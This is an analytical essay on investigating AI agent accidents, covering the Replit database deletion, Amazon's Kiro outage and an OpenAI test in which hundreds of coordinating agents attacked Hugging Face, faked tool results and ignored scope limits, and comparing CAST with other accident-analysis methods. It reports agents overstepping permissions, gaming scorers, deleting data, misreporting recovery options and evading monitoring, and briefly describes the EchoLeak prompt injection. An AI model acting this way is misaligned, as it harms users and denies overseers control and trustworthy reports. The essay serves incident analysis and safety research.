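When a user asks an agent why it deleted a database, the harness sends the model the question and the conversation so far, and the model writes an answer that fits them. The conversation may show which command ran, so the model can identify the command correctly. But the conversation does not contain the computation that led the model to choose that command, so the model has to construct a motive from the wording of the question, the rules it can see and the patterns of apology in its training data. Another model that had no part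 in the deletion could write an equally convincing confession from the same conversation.

When Lemkin asked Replit's agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, his question already included the accusation. An investigator could ask differently worded questions in fresh copies of the same conversation. If the agent said it "panicked" in one copy and said it misread a setting in another, neither answer would be good evidence of what caused the command. Nobody has published such a test for Replit or PocketOS.

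A confession can still provide leads, such as the name of a command to look for in the logs. Text that an agent wrote before acting is better evidence of its reasons, because the model reads that text when it chooses the next step. But even this text may leave out some of what influenced the model.

### Amazon's "user error"

Amazon blamed the user for a 13-hour interruption at its cloud business, AWS, in mid-December 2025. The Financial Times had reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, was involved. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* attributes the newspaper's information to four unnamed people, as AWS had not made its internal report public. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let the agent make changes without oversight.

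In its reply, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Gizmodo reports that Amazon told the Financial Times this was "not an AI autonomy issue" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. The Financial Times's source also described a second outage, but The Stack quotes Amazon as calling that claim "entirely false".

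Amazon mainly argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem with the same access. Gizmodo accepts this but replies that an AI agent did cause it. Whether AI's involvement was a coincidence depends on how often engineers with that access, facing the same fault, would have deleted the system. Amazon is right if they would have done so as often as Kiro, but if they almost never would have, the agent's behaviour was also a cause. Amazon has not published such a comparison.

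The phrase "user error" also leaves out much of the control structure. The user was an Amazon engineer running the company's own agent on one of its own services. The Decoder reports that the AI tools had an operator's permissions and that AWS made peer review mandatory only afterwards. That change went beyond correcting one user's conduct. According to Gizmodo, Amazon had reportedly steered employees towards Kiro, although some engineers preferred outside tools. An investigator would need to know who gave the agent its access, why nobody had to review the change, and whether pressure to use Kiro affected either decision.

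### The television season that an agent did not delete

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition due to air on the channel TV4 on 22 November. Its sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) repeated the account and included TV4's first replies, while *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) treated the agent's role as disputed.

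TV4 at first confirmed only a "technical breakdown". Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that the cause was human and that no AI agent had acted independently. Landymore pointed out that this did not rule out a person using an AI tool. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation later found human error, with no AI involved. TV4 does not appear to have published its evidence, but the only public basis for the claim about an agent is what Aftonbladet's sources said.

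Lindqvist said the big problem was a backup that did not work. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, but TV4 had to move the premiere to 2027. A working backup would have saved the edited programmes whether a person or an agent deleted them. If Mastiff had acted on the first reports, which were later corrected, it might have restricted its AI tools and left the backup broken.

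### Evidence that models differ

Some arguments for blaming the model are weak, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has collected better evidence that the model can be a cause. By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to hide this). Twenty-five cases involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

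In a CAST analysis, the word "knowingly" points to a flaw in the agent's control algorithm, not in its process model, so reminding such an agent of the limit may do little.

METR's list does not show how common such behaviour is. Eighteen cases come from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting from more than 100 cheating solutions. Another 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post, a difference that may reflect how much each company discloses. Two companies anonymously supplied at least one of the remaining two cases. An AI model graded the severity of all 44. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes the cases more relevant to ordinary work.

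Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the rates missing from METR's list. In December 2026, it showed that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, on the same 25 scenarios. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%. These gaps are far too large to ignore when choosing a model, even though Wang and colleagues attributed only 2% of the variation in their replications to differences between models.

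Even at the lowest rate in the tracker, 0.8%, 100 independent runs would have about a 55% chance of including at least one case of cheating. A company that ran thousands of agents would need other controls even if it used the best model in the tracker.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a hard case for a systemic explanation, because the agents recognised that they were leaving their task. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can exploit a specified weakness in a program. To measure the models' full abilities, it had turned off some of the safeguards that its products normally have. It intended the agents to work in isolation.

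In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, report that about 1,200 of the agents found one another through a shared internal service and turned it into a message board (2026). They found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI states in its own technical report that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

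Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells. These shares do not show which model was more likely to attack, because neither report says how many agents of each kind OpenAI started.

The difficulty of the tasks helps explain why the agents looked for other ways to pass. OpenAI's tests contained 898 tasks, including 198 that had never been solved by any model. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents soon found a way to generate the expected answer to any task, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by the wrong method. Many therefore attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such scorer, so an agent could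 have received full marks by submitting the answer it already had.

The agents' process model was therefore wrong about the scorer, but they understood the limits of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but also that the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Only three to six agents considered alerting people, and none did.

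Some agents held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get access). The model could therefore apply an ethical limit in some circumstances, which makes improving its training more promising than if it simply lacked the knowledge.

### What the investigators concluded

OpenAI described the incident as misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends, in a rare combination of circumstances that included impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents. It also found that training had rewarded some of the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues agreed that the test had contributed, because impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat and large budgets gave them days to organise. METR and Redwood did not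 publish separate findings, but *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) reports Greenblatt's own main conclusion that good methods for understanding and overseeing such large groups of agents do not exist.

OpenAI's report emphasises the agents' search for solutions to the tasks as a motive, while the report by Wijk and colleagues emphasises their interest in the scorer. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' work. Most agents seem to have had both motives, although the investigators had little time to check the classifier's labels.

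They also differ on whether the agents managed to falsify records. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them obvious, small-scale tests. Both can be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than these transcripts. The finding still makes METR's earlier list somewhat less reassuring. In that list, no agent had effectively erased evidence, and routine monitoring could have caught every case.

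### Which controls were absent?

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use a message board and noticed other cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared service to communicate, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. In early July, the agents overloaded the service and it went down. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

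Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer, and on 20 July found evidence that its own agents might be responsible. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI had programs that searched models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had focused them on internal coding work rather than research runs. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

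No full CAST analysis of the incident appears to exist. The table is a reconstruction from the two reports, and its last column is based partly on changes OpenAI has announced.

| Controller | Part in the incident | Missing or inadequate control |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Left the task although it recognised the limits | Reliable restraint when a task is impossible |
| Training process | Rewarded some forbidden methods | Checks on how the model reached an answer |
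| Test designers | Combined impossible tasks, large budgets and a shared service | Effective isolation and screening of tasks |
| Monitoring staff | Focused reasoning monitors on coding work | The same monitoring for research runs |
| Incident responders | Let the June run continue | Clear rules for stopping a run |
| Leaders of detection and response | Did not grasp the significance of the message board before tests resumed | A route for early signals to reach them |

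The model was still a cause of the breach, even though monitoring and response also failed. A model that stopped at an impossible task would not have attacked anyone, whether or not the monitors worked. OpenAI could also have prevented the breach by keeping the June run and its successors shut down until it understood the message board.

### How training became part of the accident

An analyst using CAST treats the model as one controller and then investigates how its control algorithm became unsafe. OpenAI shaped much of the model's behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The training process is also a controller, with rewards as its commands and scores as its feedback.

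OpenAI gives examples of agents being rewarded for using forbidden methods. It told one agent to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but its tools could not set one. It took control of more of the computer than the task allowed, changed the time and also received a reward. In STAMP, each reward is an unsafe control action because it reinforced a forbidden method.

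The training process in effect had a flawed process model that equated a high score with an acceptable solution. OpenAI also lacked timely feedback. It reviewed the model's reasoning from training only after the attack, and found that out-of-bounds probing had increased during one of the runs. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but the more serious cases rose sharply.

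These trends make training a plausible cause, but they don't measure its effect. A stronger test would be to train a matched copy of the model without the faulty rewards and give both copies the same impossible tasks. OpenAI does not report such an experiment. It did find that a product's harness and prompt could cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold, so the behaviour also depended on the conditions in which the model ran.

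The analysis can extend to the decisions behind the model's training. OpenAI explains that faults in its infrastructure and the scale of training make it hard to ensure that every task has a legitimate solution. An investigator would want to know who accepted that risk, what they knew about its effects, and whether deadlines or costs influenced the decision. OpenAI's technical report does not answer these questions. The company says it is still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents.

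### The limits on the outside investigation

OpenAI set the terms under which Wijk and colleagues worked. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The seven agreed questions covered the models, their instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and the influence of ExploitGym. How the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI responded were out of scope. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report.

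The investigators took no payment. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they mark. One of these concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. The investigators could not query that model, and OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either. With only six days on site, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running the same model had joined the attack. They warn that it made mistakes and could have misled them.

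The investigators first worked with about 80 transcripts and later about 285, which covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. When they objected that this was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them enough transcripts to cover more than 90% of activity on the message board. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent.

Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, praised the joint report but found little reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture in OpenAI's own report. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November, but argued that they fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

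The restrictions affect some conclusions more than others. The outside evidence about the agents' conduct is strong because the investigators could trace nearly all of a sample of messages to particular agents. The explanations of training, monitoring and management, where OpenAI's responsibility is greatest, rest mainly on the company's own account.

### Does systemic analysis let developers off?

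One objection to CAST is that an accident with a dozen causes can end up with nobody responsible. A developer can point to a customer's permissions, a missing backup or an unusual test and present its model as a minor factor. In its reply about Kiro, for example, Amazon named a real weakness in access control and used it to dismiss the role of AI.

But Amazon's explanation was incomplete. CAST would require Amazon to explain who set the agent's access, why no review was required and why the agent chose to delete the system. At OpenAI, the same analysis would examine the rewards, the design of the test, the coverage of the monitors and the decision to resume, all of which were the responsibility of people at the company. Calling the agents "rogue" would hide more of the company's decisions than a systemic analysis does, because it treats the model as an outsider that nobody trained or deployed.

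The objection is stronger when investigators lack access to the developer's internal records. Customers such as Grigorev and Crane published their own mistakes in detail, while outsiders know much less about how Anthropic trained the models involved. An analysis of those cases will list many failings by the customer and few by the developer, simply because the customers disclosed more. Investigators can reduce this bias by marking the developer's entry "unknown", as in the Replit analysis, and stating which records would fill it. They should not treat the lack of published evidence as a finding that training played no part.

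## What would other accident-analysis methods find?

The CAST analysis of the Replit deletion examined eight controllers and still left some entries unknown. Most working investigators use simpler methods. These methods find many of the same gaps in the same public record with less effort, but their results depend heavily on where the investigator starts and stops. The applications below are reconstructions, like the CAST analysis.

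### Five whys

An investigator using five whys asks why a problem occurred, then asks why about each answer, and treats roughly the fifth answer as the root cause. The method comes from Toyota's factories. Here are two chains of questions and answers for the disappearance of Lemkin's records.

| Why? | Starting from the agent | Starting from the database |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent ran a destructive command | The live database accepted a destructive command |
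| 2 | It was trying to repair a database that looked empty | The agent's connection could change live tables |
| 3 | It put the repair ahead of the freeze | The agent used that connection for development, which requires changing tables |
| 4 | The model does not reliably follow instructions that conflict with a task | Development and the live app shared one database |
| 5 | Its training did not make it reliable enough | Replit gave each app a single database by default |
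| Remedy | A better model | Separate databases |

Both chains are plausible, although the agent's chain relies on the agent's own explanation of what it was doing. They diverge at the first answer, and the method has no rule for choosing that answer.

The findings also depend on where the investigator stops asking why. An investigator who stopped at the third answer in the agent's chain might recommend a more forceful instruction, which Lemkin had already tried. The sixth question in the database chain would be why Replit had not yet separated the databases, and there is no answer in the public record. When Wang and colleagues recreated the accident, the loss occurred only with both a shared database and a model that would run the tests, so each chain leads to one of two necessary conditions.

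*The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) shows the same problem in the case of a hospital patient who received someone else's medication. One chain of whys ends at a badly designed wristband printer and another at a culture of "just get the job done". A full diagram of the case has 30 causal paths and more than 75 causes and contributing factors, so a single root cause covers less than 3% of the opportunities for improvement.

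Card also rejects the assumption that the last answer is the best place to intervene. A barcode reader that blocks medication until a nurse has scanned the wristband acts close to the error and would probably prevent more harm than a better printer. Similarly, a lock on destructive commands at Replit would have addressed the first answer in either chain.

A remedy based on one causal chain can also fail for reasons outside it. Card retells the case of the Lincoln Memorial in Washington, where midges flew towards the lights at sunset and soiled the walls. Turning the lights on an hour later reduced the midges by about 85%, but tourists who had come to take photographs complained, and the lights returned to their old schedule.

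NHS Education for Scotland defends five whys as a way to explore several factors rather than identify a single root cause. Used this way, with several chains of questions, the method avoids Card's main objection. In *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022), NHS England and NHS Improvement limit it to a "very superficial review" and consider it unsuitable as a main technique for accidents in complex systems. Software engineers have had a similar debate since at least 2014, when Kitchen Soap published *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)*, a critique that draws on Leveson's work.

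### Root-cause analysis

A fuller root-cause analysis arranges the events in order, attaches contributing factors to each, and then selects one or more root causes.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Contributing factors |
|---|---|---|
| By 21 May | Replit has announced separate databases and released its rollback feature | The separation is not yet the default; reason unknown |
| By 13 July | The agent overwrites the app's database without asking | No known restriction on the agent afterwards |
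| By 17 July | Lemkin orders a freeze in writing | No lock to enforce it |
| 17 or 18 July | The agent runs db:push, by its own account, and the live records disappear | Shared database, no enforced approval, a database that seemed empty |
| After the deletion | The agent says that rollback is impossible | No access to the right documentation; Lemkin relies on the chat |
| 18 or 19 July | Lemkin tries the rollback and recovers the records | The agent probably could not alter the history that the database host kept |

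This table contains most of what the CAST analysis found, and someone could assemble it in an afternoon. But the root cause depends on where the timeline starts. Leveson cites a draft NASA guideline that defines a root cause as the first action or omission in the chain that policy, practice or procedure could have controlled. Under that definition, the root cause is probably the delay in separating the databases if the timeline starts in May, and it is the agent's breach of the freeze if the timeline starts on 17 July.

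Leveson argues that investigators often stop tracing causes at an event because it is familiar, because they lack information about what came before, or because blaming it is politically acceptable. In 1972 the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, but the pilot landed the plane. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door. Investigators recommended design changes, but the company settled for a fix to stop handlers from forcing the door. Two years later a cargo door opened on another DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

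A Replit investigation that named one root cause could have left other problems in the timeline unfixed, because people tend to fix whatever the report calls the cause. Naming the agent's disobedience could have left the shared database in place, and naming the shared database could have left the agent's false claim about rollback uncorrected.

A timeline also has no obvious place for a belief, such as Lemkin's assumption that the preview and the live app had separate data. A careful investigator could add it as a contributing factor, but CAST requires the investigator to look for such beliefs.

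Card, summarising *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017), adds that hospitals often design the resulting remedies poorly or do not carry them out properly. That criticism concerns what happens after an investigation, so it would apply to CAST too.

### The Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason developed the Swiss cheese model with help from John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub in 1987 and Reason added the holes. Each slice of cheese represents a barrier against a hazard. In AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, for example, the barriers against operating on the wrong side of a patient include marking the site when the surgeon first meets the patient and checking the mark again in the operating room.

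Some holes are active failures, meaning unsafe acts by people doing the work. Others are latent conditions, weaknesses that earlier decisions left in the system. A loss occurs when a hazard passes through holes in every slice. The third column below helps check whether the barriers at Replit were independent, though it is not part of Reason's model.

| Barrier | Hole | What the barrier depended on |
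|---|---|---|
| Written freeze | The model could disregard it | The model |
| The model's own caution | It requested the command | The model |
| Approval of destructive commands | Apparently not enforced | The harness |
| Database permissions | The agent's account could change live tables | The shared database |
| Separation of development and live data | Absent by default | The shared database |
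| Rollback | None; it worked | The database host's history |
| Lemkin's knowledge that rollback existed | The agent denied it | The model |

The first two of the seven layers of protection in the drawing were hardly separate. Suppose two barriers, A and B, each miss one destructive command in ten. The chance that both miss the same command is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). If the barriers are independent, this is 1/10 × 1/10, or one in a hundred. If B always fails when A does, it is 1/10 × 1, or one in ten, so the second barrier adds no protection. A written freeze and a model's caution are close to this second case, because a model that disregards the freeze is already not being cautious.

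The shared database also removed two barriers at once, separation and restricted permissions. At PocketOS, a single token defeated both the staging environment and the attached backups. An investigator who lists barriers should ask what single mistake, credential or machine could defeat two of them.

### Is Reason's model obsolete?

Leveson has called the Swiss cheese model a version of the domino model from the 1930s, in which one event triggers the next. Her slides, *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, list bow ties, dominoes and cheese slices as different pictures of the same chain of events. She writes that each event in such a chain is necessary and sufficient for the next. She also objects that the Swiss cheese model assumes barriers are independent.

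Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replies that Leveson has misread Reason's model. A falling domino is sufficient to knock over its neighbour, but a failed barrier does not make the next one fail, and the designer expects the next one to hold. Each failure is necessary for the accident, but none is sufficient. Hopkins adds that latent conditions cover the organisational causes and long histories that Leveson says the model ignores. He concedes that real barriers are often not independent but does not consider this the model's fault.

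Hopkins makes the stronger argument about dominoes. The Replit table reads naturally as a list of necessary conditions, several of which came from decisions Replit made long before the deletion. Leveson's warning about independence is a fair criticism of how people use Reason's picture, even if his theory allows for shared weaknesses.

Larouzee and Le Coze add that critics have concentrated on the simplified drawing that Reason published for doctors in 2000. An earlier version of his model included feedback and several levels of organisation, but the simplified drawing is the one people know, and they interpret it in different ways. In a study that Larouzee and Le Coze cite, only 30% of health professionals who felt comfortable with the model identified an active error as one of the holes.

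The model is vague about why a hole exists, and Reason never intended it as a detailed method of investigation. It also poorly fits accidents in which a barrier causes the harm. At Moerdijk, the device that kept liquid out of the flare worked as designed and trapped the gas, so an investigator looking for holes could easily overlook it.

### Comparisons on the same accident

Two other methods appear often in the research. AcciMap, developed by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, is a single diagram of decisions and events at up to six levels, from government down to equipment, with arrows showing how they influenced one another. HFACS, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, turns the Swiss cheese model into a list of error types that investigators can assign to an accident.

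An AcciMap of the Replit case would place the single-database default and the marketing to non-programmers near the top, with arrows leading down to the deletion. HFACS would be harder to apply because it uses Reason's distinction between errors and violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. The agent's breach of the freeze resembles a violation if the instruction was in its context and it went ahead anyway, and an error if it had lost track of the instruction. Without the logs, an investigator would have to guess which it was. Calling it a violation would also suggest that the agent had a human kind of intention, which nobody has shown.

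*Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) applies three methods to a train derailment at Grayrigg in north-west England. The train derailed in February 2007 on a set of points whose connecting bars had failed, and one passenger died. A track manager had agreed to carry out an inspection of the points five days before the derailment but forgot. Underwood analysed the official report with STAMP, following the CAST steps, and with an Australian model based on the Swiss Cheese Model. Waterson analysed it with AcciMap, and the two then reviewed each other's results.

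All three methods led Underwood and Waterson from the broken bars to the maintenance rules and the company's management. STAMP gave the most explicit description of the railway's structure and its missing feedback. It also took about twice as long as either of the others, and its findings were spread over several documents, while the others each produced one chart. Underwood and Waterson concluded that the Swiss cheese model remains viable, that the Australian version suits practising investigators, and that STAMP may suit researchers better.

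The study is small. One person carried out each analysis, so differences in the results could come from the analyst or the method. Underwood also used two of the methods on the same report, so what he noticed with one may have influenced what he looked for with the other.

In *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter (2012) compared AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP by applying each independently in a case study. They found significant differences between the methods and recommended a modified AcciMap, with lists of failure types for each industry, rather than STAMP as it stood.

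Leveson's book reports results more favourable to her approach, STAMP. Stringfellow compared STAMP with HFACS on the crash of a Predator-B drone near Nogales, Arizona. The STAMP analysis found every factor in the published HFACS analysis and others, including problems in how the US aviation regulator approved such flights. In another comparison, Arnold found that a method used in European air traffic control communicated its findings well but was weaker than STAMP on how parts of a system interact. These comparisons show that STAMP prompts investigators to look further, but not that acting on the additional factors prevents more accidents.

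Analysts using the same method might also disagree with one another. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues found no meaningful difference between AcciMap, CAST and a third method, AcciNet, in how consistently the same person analysed an accident on two occasions. Their companion study of validity, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, called for more research before investigators use such methods with confidence.

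These studies mostly concern transport and other established industries. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, comes closer to AI agent accidents, because it compares methods by applying them to an Uber self-driving test car's collision with a pedestrian. But a car's software does not choose among database tools or explain its actions to the owner afterwards, so the results may not carry over to AI agents.

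### The case against CAST

The most obvious objection to CAST is the time it takes. If a CAST analysis takes twice as long as an AcciMap, a company with many small incidents will analyse fewer of them. Investigators also have to learn its vocabulary. Even Underwood and Waterson, who already knew STAMP, sometimes found it hard to separate the reason for an unsafe decision from its context. Replit's commercial growth is hard to classify for the same reason, since it could have been why the company released the agent early or only the context in which it did so.

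The method has no natural stopping point either. The Replit analysis could continue from the company to its investors, then to the market for coding tools and the laws that govern it. It helps to include only those responsible for a particular hazard, but regulators and investors may have some responsibility too, so an analyst still has to decide how much is enough to include them.

A wide search produces long lists of recommendations. In a worked example about a chemical plant called Citichem Oakbridge, Leveson gives the plant's managers 15 recommendations and the government and community another 13. Several contain further tasks, and the list is unranked. A small software company with such a list might begin with the cheapest items. The *CAST Handbook* calls for priorities, but somebody has to set them using other information, such as the size of the possible loss.

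CAST also needs more information from inside the organisation than the simpler methods do. Underwood and Waterson had a long official report on Grayrigg but could not tell whether years of reorganisation had made the railway riskier. The public record on Replit is much thinner. A barrier analysis of the Replit deletion looks more complete than the CAST analysis, partly because it involves fewer questions about management.

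Leveson answers some of these objections. She says many of the Citichem recommendations are simply good safety management practices, which investigators keep finding missing. A long list may therefore reflect a badly run plant. She argues that safety pays in the longer term, and that political pressure often limits investigations more than the investigators' abilities do. She considers the choice of a root cause at least as arbitrary as the choice of where to stop an analysis. The two five-whys chains support this last point.

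In her slides, she argues that STAMP is practical by listing industries that use it, from cars to nuclear power, and by citing the 2,316 people from 73 countries who registered for one year's workshop. The figures cover every tool based on STAMP, including STPA, so they are weak evidence that CAST is practical to use after an accident. They also don't show whether two analysts would reach the same findings.

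### Which method suits which incident?

The table summarises what each method adds to the analysis of the Replit case. The costs are rough judgements, except for the comparison of AcciMap with CAST, which comes from the Grayrigg study.

| Method | What it asks | What it finds | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five whys | What caused the previous answer? | The model or the shared database, depending on the first answer | Every other path | Very low |
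| Root-cause analysis | What happened in what order, and what contributed? | Most gaps, including the earlier overwrite | Beliefs and slow changes, unless the investigator adds them | Moderate |
| Swiss cheese | Which barriers failed? | Missing approval and separation | Reasons for the holes; shared weaknesses, unless the investigator checks | Low to moderate |
| HFACS | Which types of error occurred? | Categories for the actions of Lemkin and Replit's staff | A clear category for the agent | Moderate, with training |
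| AcciMap | Which decisions at each level influenced the event? | Links from Replit's defaults and marketing to the deletion | Some missing feedback | About half that of CAST |
| CAST | Why did each controller's actions seem reasonable, and which controls were inadequate? | False beliefs, missing feedback and gaps at every level | Answers that require inside records | High |

A minor mishap, such as an agent deleting sample records in a development copy, needs only a short timeline and two or three chains of "why" questions, each with a different starting point. But the size of the loss is a poor guide to whether a mishap is minor. The agent's earlier overwrite of Lemkin's database was a warning, though it may have looked like a nuisance. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) advises companies to decide clearly which incidents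 deserve investigation, and includes near misses among them. For an agent, the decision should depend on what the same command would have done to live data.

A serious loss justifies CAST if the investigators can interview staff and read the logs. They can build the timeline first, since CAST needs one anyway, and use a list of barriers to check for shared weaknesses. An AcciMap may then be the better way to show managers the result. If the investigators have only public records, they can still use CAST to work out what to ask.

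CAST would take too long to apply to hundreds of incidents, and an organisation needs fixed categories to count and compare them. HFACS has such categories for human errors, and the modified AcciMap that Salmon and colleagues recommend would provide them for a whole industry. Either would need new categories for agents, such as using a stray credential or giving a false report about recovery. The usefulness of the categories depends on the quality of the incident reports, and Hulme, Stanton and colleagues recommend better reporting systems in their review of systems-based methods.

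The organisation can then apply CAST to a few cases from the largest or most dangerous categories. Walsh and Schulker similarly classified 100 AI incidents and analysed one in full.

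## What evidence does an investigator need?

The records needed to fill the "unknown" entries in the Replit analysis are not public, so a simpler method than CAST would not fill them either. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records that can explain an agent accident and matches each kind to the causes it could confirm or rule out.

### Causes and the records that test them

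The framework has three groups of causes. System factors are choices built into the agent, which stay the same from task to task. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, such as a vague request or a tool with more access than the job requires. Cognitive errors are the agent's visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. Ezell and colleagues use the term "cognitive errors" without assuming that an agent has a human-like mind. The Replit examples in the table are a reconstruction.

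| Group | Covers | Possible example at Replit | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, feedback, learning methods, system prompt, harness | The harness did not enforce the freeze | System documentation, change logs, logs from each part of the harness |
| Contextual factors | Task, tools, available information | The agent's connection could change live tables | User's prompts, tool permissions, state of the database before and after |
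| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making, action | The agent took an empty result to mean an empty database | The model's written reasoning, responses and actions |

Investigators often need private records to tell whether an agent made a mistake in observation or understanding, which corresponds to a flaw in the process model, or in decision-making, which corresponds to a flaw in the control algorithm. In 2025 researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. It is unclear from the public advisories on this weakness, called EchoLeak, whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised that they came from outside and followed them anyway. Clearer marking of outside text might prevent the first mistake but would do little about the second. To find out which happened,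 an investigator would need the email, the product's internal prompts and the model's reasoning, and would have to check that reasoning against the other logs.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that every incident report give the exact model and product version, the tools and their permissions, and a redacted log. Companies should keep more detailed records for investigators, including complete inputs and outputs for each component, how the agent gained access to each tool, and the tool's state before, during and after the accident. At PocketOS, investigators could have used the record of access to trace the agent's access to the token in the unrelated file.

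Investigators need change logs because the developer may not know what caused the problem. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes had each looked beneficial but caused the problem in combination. An investigator would need a list of the changes to test such a suspicion.

The framework covers the agent and its surroundings better than it covers the company. Its three categories of records (activity logs, system documentation and access, and tool information) leave out managers' decisions, customer complaints and interviews with staff. A CAST analysis needs these to explain why a known hazard stayed in a product.

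### A checklist for the Replit deletion

In the table, the holders are inferences from how the product worked.

| Record | What is public | Probable holder | Claim it would settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | Screenshots that Lemkin chose | Replit, Lemkin | Whether the freeze was in the model's context when it requested the command |
| Model's reasoning before the command | Nothing | Replit, perhaps Anthropic | Whether an empty-looking database prompted the command |
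| System prompt, harness code and logs | Nothing | Replit | Whether anything outside the model checked the command |
| The db:push script | Its name, from the agent | Replit, Lemkin | Whether the script could delete data, and whether it skipped a warning |
| Database log | Nothing | Neon, Replit | Which command removed the records, and when |
| Database account's permissions | Only that the agent could change live data | Neon, Replit | Whether the agent could also have destroyed the history used for recovery |
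| Time of the restored snapshot | Nothing | Neon, Replit | Whether Lemkin lost any later records |
| Model and version | Press reports | Replit | Whether another model would have acted differently in a rerun |
| Release plans for separate databases | A third party's summary | Replit | Why Replit had not yet separated live data |
| Handling of Lemkin's earlier complaints | His posts | Replit | Whether staff recognised the overwrite as a warning |

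The database log would be the most useful single piece of evidence because it would show when the records disappeared. If they disappeared before db:push ran, another command deleted them, and requiring approval for db:push would not have prevented the loss. If they disappeared when db:push ran, most press accounts are right about which command deleted them. The shared database was a cause in either case.

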